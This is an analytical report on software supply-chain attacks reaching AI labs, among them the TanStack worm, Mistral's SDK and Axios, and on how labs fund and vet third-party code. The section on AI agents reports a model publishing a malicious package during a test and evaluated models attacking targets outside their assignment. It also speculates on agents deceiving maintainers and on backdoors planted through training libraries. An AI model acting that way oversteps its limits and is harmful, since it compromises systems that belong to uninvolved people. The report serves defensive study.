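### Mistral's packages and the repositories for sale

Mistral AI says in *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), advisory MAI-2026-002, that the attack involved one developer's device. It says an automated worm, a program that spreads by itself, then led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to connect to Mistral's models.

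The malicious npm versions failed because they referred to a missing file, but the PyPI version worked. When a program on Linux loaded the package, a hidden process started and collected credentials. The downloaded file shared the name "transformers" with a popular Hugging Face library, so it would look ordinary on an AI developer's computer. The advisory tells customers to search their saved container images for the malicious version, since an image built during the attack would still contain it after PyPI had removed it.

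GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the malicious PyPI version had no matching commit or release run in the genuine project, and that whoever uploaded it bypassed the usual release pipeline. This suggests stolen publishing credentials, probably from the infected device, though Mistral doesn't say so. Because the malicious code was not in Mistral's public source code, even a full review of that source would have missed it.

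TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more. According to TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, the group offered to sell Mistral's code repositories for $25,000 and threatened to publish them free if nobody bought them within a week. The claim was unverified in mid-May. Mistral's advisory says the attack had no impact on its infrastructure, but doesn't mention stolen repositories. Both accounts could be true, because a thief could copy code through one developer's account without damaging any infrastructure.

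Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they have, so the claim deserves some suspicion. The low price may mean that the code wasn't valuable, or only that the sellers wanted money quickly. If the claim was true, the theft might still help someone tamper with a model later. Private code can show which packages a company installs, which versions it pins, and what its build system checks. An attacker who knew this could target a package the company uses, instead of infecting hundreds and hoping that one was useful.

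### Who TeamPCP are, and what they wanted

On 26 August 2026 police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* reports 14 charges between them. The charges include unauthorised modification of data, but police haven't said that the data was related to AI models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

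ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of the police press conference, gives some idea of the motive. AFP Commander Graeme Marshall said that the group could have sold its access to other criminals, copied data, or locked up an organisation's systems for ransom. He declined to name any victims. An FBI official said that investigators were looking at other people in several countries, so the arrests may not have ended the group.

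It is also uncertain which attacks TeamPCP carried out. Krebs connects the group with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages in 2025. But Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says in Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) that there is no sign TeamPCP made the original worm. He says the group copied it and that its author is unknown. "Mini Shai-Hulud" is the later version that hit TanStack. Krebs reports that somebody published the source code of another version in May, so other people can now copy that too.

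Eriksen adds that the group was "not especially sophisticated". Its strength was quickly adopting techniques that others had published. This is probably the most important fact about TeamPCP for frontier labs, because if moderately skilled attackers could get code onto OpenAI's devices through an indiscriminate attack, a well-funded government service that targeted OpenAI could probably do it too. TeamPCP may not have been able to alter a model, though, because changing one in a particular way requires knowledge of the company's training code, whereas the same malware can steal passwords at any company.

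### AI agents that attacked open-source projects

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured cybersecurity test. The package ran on 15 systems. Although the model was working on an evaluation, the people who installed the package faced the same problem as if a criminal had written it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked. In September it reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The results show that a model can carry out the whole attack, but they are weak evidence of how often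 this would happen in ordinary use, because the runs were simulated and the public version of Astra has safeguards that the tested version lacked.

AI agents could matter most for the slowest method of attack, deceiving a maintainer. Jia Tan spent more than two years deceiving the maintainer of xz. A person can do that to only a few projects at a time, but an agent that writes decent patches and polite emails could do it to hundreds. Maintainers would have trouble telling the agent from the many honest contributors who now use AI to write their code. We don't yet know whether an agent could keep up the deception for two years.

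### Where the malicious code stopped

Most of the cases met the first three conditions for at least one user. They differ mainly in where the malicious code ran.

| Attack | Where the code ran | What attackers got | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Machines with PyTorch's nightly version | Keys, settings and small files | Dependence, upstream compromise, admission |
| PyTorch demonstration, 2023 | PyTorch's own build machines | Tokens, which the researchers reported | Upstream compromise, as a demonstration |
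| Ultralytics, 2024 | Users' machines | Computing power | Dependence, upstream compromise, admission |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Users' machines and pipelines | Credentials | Dependence, upstream compromise, admission |
| Axios, March 2026 | OpenAI's app-signing workflow | Probably not the certificate | Dependence, upstream compromise, admission |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Two devices at OpenAI, one at Mistral | Limited credentials at OpenAI; disputed at Mistral | Dependence, upstream compromise, admission |

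The available evidence doesn't show that these attacks met the fourth condition, reach. Signing workflows and employees' laptops are a long way from a training cluster, but some compromised packages would have been much closer. On 30 April 2026, attackers compromised PyTorch Lightning, a library that runs the training loop for models written in PyTorch. Code in that position can read every batch of data and every update to the weights, so a malicious release would meet the reach condition as soon as a training run loaded it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek don't list Lightning in their disclosures about training software. Smaller companies and university groups are more likely to depend on it.

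None of these accounts reports that an attack altered a model. The FBI lists four pieces of TeamPCP malware. It says three steal credentials and describes the fourth, Mini Shai-Hulud, only as a worm that spreads through npm and PyPI. This is fairly good evidence about the malware itself, since investigators had copies to examine, but much weaker evidence about what other people later did with the credentials. The FBI warns that groups connected with TeamPCP will probably use them long after the original attacks, and someone who logs in with a stolen password may leave no malware to examine.

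How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that an attack of this kind has altered a frontier model, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. (Both numbers are invented.) Having heard nothing, they should lower their estimate only slightly:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

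If the chance of hearing about it were 90%, the same silence would bring the estimate down to about 0.5%.

The public probably wouldn't hear about a backdoored model. A company investigating stolen credentials looks through login records and network traffic, which wouldn't show whether a model had a backdoor. The model might behave normally until somebody used the trigger. A company that did find a backdoor would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and police have declined to name victims even of ordinary theft.

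The public cases are also a biased sample, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. A worm that releases hundreds of malicious versions in a day is bound to attract attention, and TeamPCP could accept that because it made money from whatever it stole before it was noticed. Someone who wanted to alter one lab's model would do better to compromise a single obscure package, steal no passwords, and avoid spreading to anyone else.

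## What AI companies spend on securing upstream software

A lab can make an upstream compromise less likely by helping to fund security for the projects it uses. In early 2026 technology companies, including the leading labs, announced $14 million in grants for this. They have also searched open-source code for flaws, paid engineers to maintain it, and bought some projects outright. By a standard economic argument, they will still spend too little.

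### Why each user underpays

When a company funds a security audit of an open-source project, the improved code protects everyone who uses it, including rivals that paid nothing. If each company weighs the cost only against its own benefit, they will turn down work that is worth far more to all of them together than it costs.

As an invented example, suppose 100 companies use a library, a malicious release would cost each of them $10 million, and a $1 million audit would cut the chance of such a release from 2% to 1%. The audit would save each company an expected $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million). Together they would save $10 million, ten times the cost of the audit, but none of them would pay for it alone.

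That conclusion depends on nobody having very much to lose. An audit that costs c and lowers the chance of a compromise by p is worth buying for any company whose loss L satisfies:

p × L > c

In the example, that means any company that would lose more than $100 million. A lab could easily lose that much. If a compromised framework forced it to repeat a training run and delay a release, at a cost of $500 million, the audit would be worth $5 million to it, and it should pay even if the other 99 companies contribute nothing. The economist Mancur Olson described groups like this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and observed that the small members tend to rely on the large one to pay.

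But a lab with a lot to lose has a stronger reason to spend on security in general than to spend upstream. The same $1 million could pay for checks on everything the lab downloads, which would cover thousands of projects without helping its rivals. Upstream money also has to cover many projects. The reference stack from KTH has 11,508 transitive dependencies, and $12.5 million divided equally among them comes to about $1,090 each. Nobody has a good estimate of how much an audit lowers the chance of a compromise.

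If a backdoored model hurt its users, the lab would bear only part of the loss, so a lab that spent what was best for itself on security would still spend too little from everyone else's point of view.

If this is right, labs should support upstream projects mainly where they get something that other users don't. That is roughly what they do.

### Grants to Python and other projects

In January 2026 Anthropic promised $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the Python language and PyPI. The foundation describes the gift as focused on security. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, quotes an announcement that it will also sustain the foundation's core work. He adds that the gift was especially welcome because the foundation had withdrawn a National Science Foundation grant application the previous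 October.

Anthropic is backing the Python Software Foundation's security work with $1.5 million. The plans include tools to automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI (Help Net Security, *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*). At present, checks mostly begin after somebody reports a package. The foundation also wants to build a dataset of known malware to help design the tools.

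The grant for a tool to review every PyPI upload is probably the best targeted, because such a review would work however the attacker got the right to publish. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and Mistral's package both went through PyPI. But known malware mostly steals passwords or mines cryptocurrency, and a tool designed around those examples might miss a release that altered gradients, because it would look nothing like them.

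The larger grant came on 17 March 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's Alpha-Omega and Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) initiatives manage the money. The announcement gives only AWS's share, $2.5 million. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts five corporate groups among the donors, and an equal split between them would also be $2.5 million each. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have given about that much, though neither amount is confirmed.

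Alpha-Omega says it has made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million, an average of roughly $290,000. One of its projects helped the Rust Foundation introduce Trusted Publishing, in which a registry gives a short-lived token to a project's release workflow. This counters TeamPCP's usual method, because maintainers no longer need to keep a long-lived token that malware could copy. Trusted Publishing wouldn't stop someone who took over the workflow itself, as the attackers did at TanStack.

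But most of the new money is meant, AWS says, to help projects deal with a surge in vulnerability reports that people write or improve with AI. The donors include companies that sell the AI models, so those companies are partly paying to relieve a problem their own products helped cause.

### Bugs found, confirmed and fixed

The companies also search open-source code for vulnerabilities themselves. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released to the public. By 22 May the project had about 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which it says underpin much of the internet and its own infrastructure.

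The model first produces a list of possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic passes some of these to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. It sends others to maintainers without that independent check.

According to Anthropic's running totals (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate bugs by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), including bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude's severity ratings were less reliable at the top of the scale. Of the 302 reviewed findings it rated critical, the firms agreed on 170.

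One of OpenAI's two programmes is Codex Security, a scanning tool that it offers to companies and, for free, to open-source maintainers. In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. OpenAI says its reports to open-source projects led to 14 entries in the CVE list, the standard public register of vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the scanned projects included tools that power OpenAI's own workloads.

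The second programme, Patch the Planet, focuses more on fixing bugs. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to look for bugs, review every finding by hand, and often write the fix. In the first week they worked on 19 projects and submitted 64 sets of changes, 37 of which maintainers had accepted, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A later Trail of Bits tally covers 72 codebases.

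| Programme | Reports to maintainers | Who checked them first | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | Mostly outside firms for 467; no further check for 1,129 | 97 |
| Anthropic, by 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | Outside firms for 1,862; no independent check for 3,225 | 629 |
| Patch the Planet, undated | 2,055 | Trail of Bits engineers | 472 |

The May totals for reports and fixes come from an Openwall mailing-list post (2026). The Patch the Planet total includes reports that turned out not to need a fix, so it isn't a count of confirmed bugs.

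Since 2016, Google has run OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service for open-source projects. Google DeepMind also builds CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security fixes, and said in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 fixes in six months. That is far fewer than Anthropic's thousands of reports, but each fix saved a maintainer some work.

### Why bug-finding does little about stolen passwords

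Bug-finding programmes look for accidental flaws in a project's existing code. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can upload a new version containing malicious code without exploiting any such flaw. Finding every bug in Mistral's public source code, for example, wouldn't have stopped the malicious package on PyPI.

Bugs in the release process are an exception. Trail of Bits' public list of issues includes five Python projects whose release workflows exposed a PyPI publishing token before the step that needed it. An attacker who had compromised a tool that ran in an earlier step could have taken the token and published a malicious release. One of the five is pip-audit, a vulnerability scanner like Trivy.

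Trail of Bits rated all five "info", which is below low severity. The rating makes sense for each project alone, since an attacker would first have to compromise something else. But TeamPCP spread by using one compromised project to get into the next, so fixing these workflows may have done more against such attacks than fixing many of the higher-rated bugs. The engineers also gave python.org an automatic check for unsafe workflows, which should catch later mistakes.

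Finding more bugs can make it easier for malicious releases to get in. Anthropic advises organisations to test and install security fixes faster, since attackers can now use AI to exploit known flaws quickly. OpenAI was introducing settings that block very new packages when the TanStack attack reached it. Both policies are sensible, but they conflict whenever a new release might contain either an urgent fix or malware. As the number of fixes grows, labs have to decide more often whether a release is safe to install quickly.

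### What maintainers object to

Maintainers complain most often about the volume of reports. Anthropic reports that several said they were severely short of time, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also lowered its totals in November because many of its reports duplicated its other findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so some maintainers had presumably spent time reading about the same bug twice.

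Many AI-written bug reports from other people are also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a stream of worthless AI-written submissions. An unnamed maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits says the AI reports their project usually gets are right that there is a bug, but almost always wrong about what the project is supposed to protect against.

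Maintainers also point out that someone still has to fix the vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, says in the Linux Foundation announcement that grants alone won't solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams, though he expects OpenSSF's help with sorting reports to be useful. Anthropic's experience gives the complaint some support. Customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

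In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for why so few of the bugs it reported had been fixed. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before details become public, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and the maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation has since weakened, because by November more than 90 days had passed for every bug reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes recorded by November were for those bugs, they would cover only 39% of them. Meanwhile, the number of reported bugs without a known fix had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

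In response to complaints about quality, the company says that the outside firms check reports before sending them, and that it sends unchecked reports when maintainers ask for them. But by November, 63% of its reports had gone out without an independent check, and the dashboard doesn't show how many of those the maintainers had asked for.

OpenAI says in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that its models produce many false positives, which is why an engineer reviews every report. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 23% of the Patch the Planet reports, compared with 12% of Anthropic's. This is some evidence that paying people to write fixes helps, but it isn't a fair test because Patch the Planet works with projects that agreed to take part, while Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects.

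Trail of Bits publishes glowing comments from maintainers, but these are weak evidence because they appear on the programme's own website. The response from aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, is better evidence. Its maintainers received a group of carefully checked reports and wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours, which shows that volunteers can work quickly when the reports are good, at least on a batch of eight.

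### Paying for PyTorch

Training frameworks depend more on companies paying engineers to work on them than on grants and bug-finding, which get most of the publicity. In 2022, Meta moved PyTorch to the new PyTorch Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation's governing board included AMD, AWS and Google Cloud, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022).

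By February 2026 the PyTorch Foundation had 33 member organisations and hosted vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray as well as PyTorch (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). DeepSpeed is Microsoft's library for training across many GPUs, and Ray spreads work over many machines. The foundation has a working group on security and another on the systems that build and test the code. Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute engineers, hardware or expertise to the build and test systems.

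Stawinski and Khan got into PyTorch through its test machines in 2023, so these systems matter a great deal for security. When the foundation describes its work on them, it mostly discusses reliability and cost, but well-run machines are also easier to secure.

An earlier version of the PyTorch Foundation's membership page listed a top fee of $150,000 a year, plus Linux Foundation membership. If all 33 members had paid that fee, the total would have been just under $5 million a year, but many belong to cheaper tiers. Membership also buys benefits that non-members don't get. Under the newer tiers, for example, every three Gold members share one seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board. Such benefits give a company a private reason to help pay for a shared project, which is a standard way around the free-rider problem.

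AI companies probably spend far more on salaries than on grants. Fifty engineers working on PyTorch at $300,000 each (both numbers are invented) would cost $15 million a year, more than the whole joint grant. Nobody publishes how much of this work is for security. A company that employs reviewers, replaces people who leave and protects their laptops is improving security even if it counts the spending as product development.

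Chinese companies now help to pay as well. The Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud and the chipmaker Cambricon joined at the top tier in September 2026. Alibaba Cloud, the company behind Qwen, therefore supplies models that other developers train with and helps fund the software they train on.

### Buying the project

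A company that can't capture the benefit of securing a project can buy the project. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that it was buying Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and installs their packages. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already depended on Bun. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes uv, a popular Python package manager. Neither company disclosed a price. In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported.

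The Hugging Face price is more than 900 times the $14 million in grants, but it would be misleading to count it as security spending. Nvidia was buying a business, and Anthropic and OpenAI wanted tools and engineers for their coding products. Security may improve as a side effect, because each new owner has money, a security team and its own products at risk.

Of these, Astral matters most to how packages get into training software. If rival labs use Astral's uv, OpenAI would own a tool that helps determine which code is installed on their machines. A realistic worry is that someone who broke into OpenAI could use its access to publish a malicious version of uv. I don't expect OpenAI itself to abuse its control, since anyone can read uv's code and the damage to the company's reputation would be enormous. The purchase also gives rivals less reason to help pay for uv, because they would be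 subsidising a competitor.

### How much of this reaches training software

Neither of the two big grants names a training library as a recipient. The gift to the Python Software Foundation still helps indirectly, because a safer PyPI benefits labs that install packages from it. The joint grant is for open-source software in general, and some of it could go to training libraries later.

None of the projects that Anthropic had named by November is a training library. It names a project only once the private disclosure period ends, so PyTorch or JAX could be among those it has not yet named. The named projects include software that a training cluster may well use, such as the Linux kernel and runc, which starts containers. The bug in runc could have let a malicious container image write to files outside the container. Anthropic has also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts from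 now on, which is the clearest link so far between a lab's search for bugs and the software it uses.

For Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits lists more than 40 issues in the inference engine vLLM. Most of them would let a user waste memory or computing time with a strange request, which matters little when the lab sends all the requests itself. But seven concern pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact version. When a user specified a version of a model's code or files, vLLM in certain cases didn't apply it to all of them. A lab might then have loaded files it hadn't checked, while believing it had pinned them.

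Companies help pay for PyTorch, JAX and PyPI. Small packages like xz have no corporate owner and may not attract sponsors. A bug-finding programme could scan them cheaply, but in 2022 xz needed a trustworthy second maintainer, and a longer list of bugs would have given Lasse Collin one more reason to accept help from Jia Tan.

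## How labs vet, copy and isolate third-party code

A lab decides which versions of third-party code to install, when, and on which machines, however much it spends upstream. Those decisions determine the third condition, admission, and the layout of the lab's network largely determines the fourth, reach. Most of the controls are standard in the software industry, and each stops only some attacks.

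### Pinned versions and private mirrors

A program's list of dependencies often allows a range of versions, such as 1.14 or later of a library. The package manager installs the newest version that fits, so a malicious release can get in without anyone at the lab choosing it. Pinning prevents this by naming one exact version, preferably with its cryptographic hash. The package manager then rejects the downloaded file if its hash doesn't match the recorded one.

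A version name without a hash is weaker, because the project's owner may be able to attach the same name to different code. OpenAI's app-signing workflow downloaded the malicious version of Axios, an incident that OpenAI traced to two errors in the workflow. One of the workflow's actions, which are reusable steps in GitHub's build system, used a floating tag, a label that the action's owner can move to new code at any time. Nobody can move a commit hash, because it is calculated from the code itself. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes the package manager ignore very new versions.

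Fixing the tag alone might not have been enough, because an action whose own code never changes can still fetch the newest version of a library each time it runs. A lab also has to pin what the action downloads.

Pinning also doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious when the lab chose it. A lab that pins everything but lets a program update the pins every night gets almost no protection.

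An internal mirror is a lab's own store of packages. If the lab's machines can install only from the mirror, its security team can apply every other rule in one place. A mirror can also stop attacks like the torchtriton compromise, because the lab can decide in advance which source to use for each package name.

But a mirror may keep a malicious package after the public registry has deleted it. Mistral AI warned customers to check their private mirrors and caches for this reason.

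### How long to wait before installing

A minimum release age works only if somebody finds the malware before the waiting period ends. If a malicious version stays available for a time T and the lab waits for a time D, the lab can still install it for:

exposure = T − D, or zero if D is longer than T

According to the Axios maintainer's timeline, which the security researcher Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a mailing list, the first malicious version appeared on npm at 00:21 UTC and was removed at 03:15, 174 minutes later. Tafani-Dereeper's *axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026) gives the removal time as 03:25, ten minutes later. For Mistral's npm packages, CIRCL's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* gives a window of 188 minutes, from 22:45 to 01:53 UTC. Those packages didn't work, but Mistral's PyPI release did, and it was up for two to four hours.

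| Malicious release | Time available | Exposure with a one-day delay | Exposure with a seven-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | About 3 hours | None | None |
| Mistral npm packages | 188 minutes | None | None |
| PyTorch Lightning | About 18 hours (uncertain) | None | None |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | About 4 days | None |
| xz Utils | About 34 days | About 33 days | About 27 days |

The eighteen-hour figure for Lightning comes from a weak source, CipherWatch's *PyTorch Lightning PyPI Package Compromised* (2026), and is hard to reconcile with the dates. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* dates both versions to 30 April, and the project's advisory, which OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces, appeared the same day. The figure can be right only if the attackers published very early that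 day or PyPI removed the packages late. A one-day delay would have been enough in either case, though with only about six hours to spare if CipherWatch is right.

Even a six-hour delay would have blocked the compromised Axios and Mistral npm packages. The argument for waiting a week is based on attacks like torchtriton, which happened over Christmas and took days to discover. The xz attack would have outlasted any delay that most companies would tolerate.

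The rule has to cover every dependency, including transitive ones, and measure age from the release of the exact version. The Axios attacker hid the malware in a second package, plain-crypto-js, and had published an earlier version of that package more than 18 hours before the malicious Axios release. A rule that measured age from a package's first release would have counted those hours toward the waiting period.

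A lab that waits relies on someone else to find the malware. Outsiders spotted the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack admits that detection might have taken far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken the project's tests. Attackers can also suppress warnings, as when the Axios attacker used the maintainer's account to delete users' reports of the compromise.

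Even if every company waited a week before using new releases, leaving no early users to notice problems, security companies could still find malicious code because they scan releases as they appear. Aikido's researchers found the malicious Lightning versions, for instance. The more serious weakness is that code could outlast a seven-day delay if scanners missed it because it did nothing for eight days, or acted only on a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

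Quick detection does not remove the need to wait, however, because automated builds can install a package long before anyone has looked at it. The TanStack attacker began publishing at 19:20 UTC, and at 19:21 the malware ran on build machines at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

Waiting also delays security fixes, and how much that matters depends on the machine. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 1 release in 10,000 is malware that someone will expose within a week, and 1 in 1,000 fixes a flaw that an attacker would use against the lab within that week. If both would do the same damage, waiting a week is ten times as risky as installing at once. On a training cluster that the internet can't reach, the second figure might fall to 1 in 100,000, and installing at once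 would then be ten times as risky as waiting. Labs should therefore update public web servers quickly but wait before updating training images.

Labs can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as one, so someone has to read the change before granting the exception.

### Keeping a copy and reading it

Vendoring means keeping a reviewed copy of outside code in the lab's own repository, where an upstream attacker can't change it. When an engineer wants a newer version, the differences show up as an ordinary proposed change, which a colleague can read before approving.

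Google engineers Potvin and Levenberg (2016) wrote in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* that the company reserves one area of its main repository for open-source code and aims to keep only one version of each project there. This saves reviewers from checking several versions of the same library, but a bad version can reach every team that uses the library.

The security of copied code can depend on whether a lab takes it from the project's public repository or from a release archive. A lab that copied xz from the repository would have avoided the backdoor, because the script that activated it was only in the release archive.

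No lab can read all the third-party code it uses. The KTH reference stack has about 392 million lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, reading it once would take 784,000 hours, or about 390 years for someone working 2,000 hours a year. Labs can realistically review changes to the most important projects and use software to check the rest.

Automated review checks for warning signs, such as a new dependency, code that runs during installation, or a maths library that starts opening network connections. According to Tafani-Dereeper, the malicious Axios releases added a dependency that installed a program to control the victim's computer remotely. Someone reading only the changes to Axios might have seen little more than an unfamiliar name in the list of dependencies. A tool that flagged any new dependency and inspected its contents would have revealed more.

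Blocking installation scripts also helps against some attacks. It could have stopped the TanStack malware, which ran when someone installed a package, but not the malicious Mistral package on PyPI, which ran only when a program loaded it.

Neither kind of review is likely to catch a few wrong lines in a GPU kernel, since a malware scanner would find only arithmetic, which the file is supposed to contain. Numerical comparisons like DeepSeek's are a better check.

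### Building the software again

Many packages arrive already compiled, so the file that runs isn't the file a reviewer can read. A hermetic build partly addresses this by declaring every input in advance, fixing each one by hash, and cutting off the network during the build. If OpenAI's signing workflow had been hermetic, it couldn't have downloaded a new Axios release halfway through. A lab that builds its training images this way removes the easiest path from a public registry to the training cluster. Hermetic builds don't protect against a malicious file on the declared list.

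A reproducible build gives the same output, bit for bit, whenever someone repeats it from the same inputs, so two parties can check each other's builds. If a lab builds a library on its own machines and gets a different file from the one on PyPI, either the build isn't fully reproducible or someone has tampered with one copy. Timestamps, file order and compiler versions can all cause harmless differences, and it takes a lot of work to eliminate these so that a mismatch is a useful sign of tampering.

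Independent rebuilders compile a project's public source on their own machines and publish the results for others. As SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains, a break-in at the project's build system doesn't spread to them. But they would still compile any malicious code in the source itself.

cuBLAS has no public source code, so nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild it. A lab can check that its copy came from NVIDIA, but it has to trust NVIDIA's build system.

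### Malicious packages with valid attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how someone built a package. It typically names the source repository, build system and workflow. A lab can reject any package whose attestation is missing or names the wrong repository.

This check works well against stolen passwords. The Axios attacker published from a hijacked account and bypassed the project's signed release pipeline, according to Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026). The Lightning compromise seems similar. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* reports that the release's metadata fits an upload made with valid credentials outside the normal release path, though it doesn't establish how the attacker got them. Phoenix Security and Safety both sell security products, but their findings match what GitLab found for Mistral's PyPI package.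 A lab that required an attestation from the usual pipeline should have rejected the Axios release. The same policy would reject the many harmless packages whose maintainers don't sign anything, which is a good reason few companies apply it to every package.

The policy would have accepted the TanStack packages, because their signatures were valid and their attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build machines. The attacker had proposed a change to the project, and an unsafe setting let code from that proposal run with the project's privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache that different builds share to save time. When the maintainers later ran a genuine release, the pipeline loaded those files. Code in them then took the pipeline's temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

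These attestations did not reach SLSA Build Level 3, according to SLSA's maintainers, although several reports said they did, including one by the French technology site Clubic. npm's built-in attestations reach Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and a signed record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't contaminate another's cache and no build can access the signing key. TanStack's pipeline met neither isolation requirement, and a build system that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack.

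SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their standard, but the correction is fair because the isolation rules are part of the published specification. But a lab downloading a package can't easily tell whether the system that built it was properly isolated. Level 3 also doesn't cover whether the source code is malicious, so a maintainer like Jia Tan could produce valid Level 3 attestations for a package containing a backdoor.

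Isolation can also shift trust to a third party. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to use a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

One sign of the TanStack attack was that both pipeline runs that published malicious packages had failed, because the malware broke the tests. Ordinary tools for checking attestations don't check whether the run succeeded. An alarm for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes, but the next attacker can avoid it by writing malware that doesn't break the tests.

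In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of another npm package, all of which had valid provenance, as in the TanStack case (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

After the Axios attack, OpenAI began installing settings that block recently released packages and software that validates the provenance of new ones. If that software checked only for a valid signature from the expected source, it would have accepted the TanStack packages. The release-age rule would have blocked them, and OpenAI says the updated settings would have prevented the download.

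### Approved programs and separate machines

Some malicious packages will get through, so labs also limit what downloaded code can do. With binary allowlisting, a computer runs only programs on an approved list, so an engineer who accidentally downloads an unknown program can't start it.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists binary allowlisting among more than 100 security controls. In its longer 2025 report on these safeguards, the company claims only that allowlisting and monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". That modest claim is sensible because AI engineers need Python, so the allowlist has to permit it, and the malicious Mistral package started its password-stealing malware through Python. To stop that, the list would have to cover scripts as well as programs, which would be very frustrating for researchers who write new scripts all day.

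Malware can also attach itself to approved tools. Clubic reports that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware left instructions in the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so it started again whenever the programmer opened either one. Uninstalling the infected package didn't remove the malware, so wiping the laptop is safer.

Separating laptops from training clusters limits what a thief can do with stolen credentials. If an engineer's everyday account can't change the training image or log in to the cluster, a thief with that engineer's passwords can't either. Engineers still need a way to get code onto the cluster, so the separation depends on how secure that route is. To protect it, a lab can require a second person to approve each change and can issue credentials that expire within an hour.

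Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the TanStack malware had stolen, but missed one. Someone used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom. The company's staff scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and reviewed 2,300 sets of changes in one critical repository. The security firm Mandiant independently examined the logs and found no evidence of tampering with production code. These checks took far more work than replacing a few passwords, and a model's weights are much harder to check than ordinary code.

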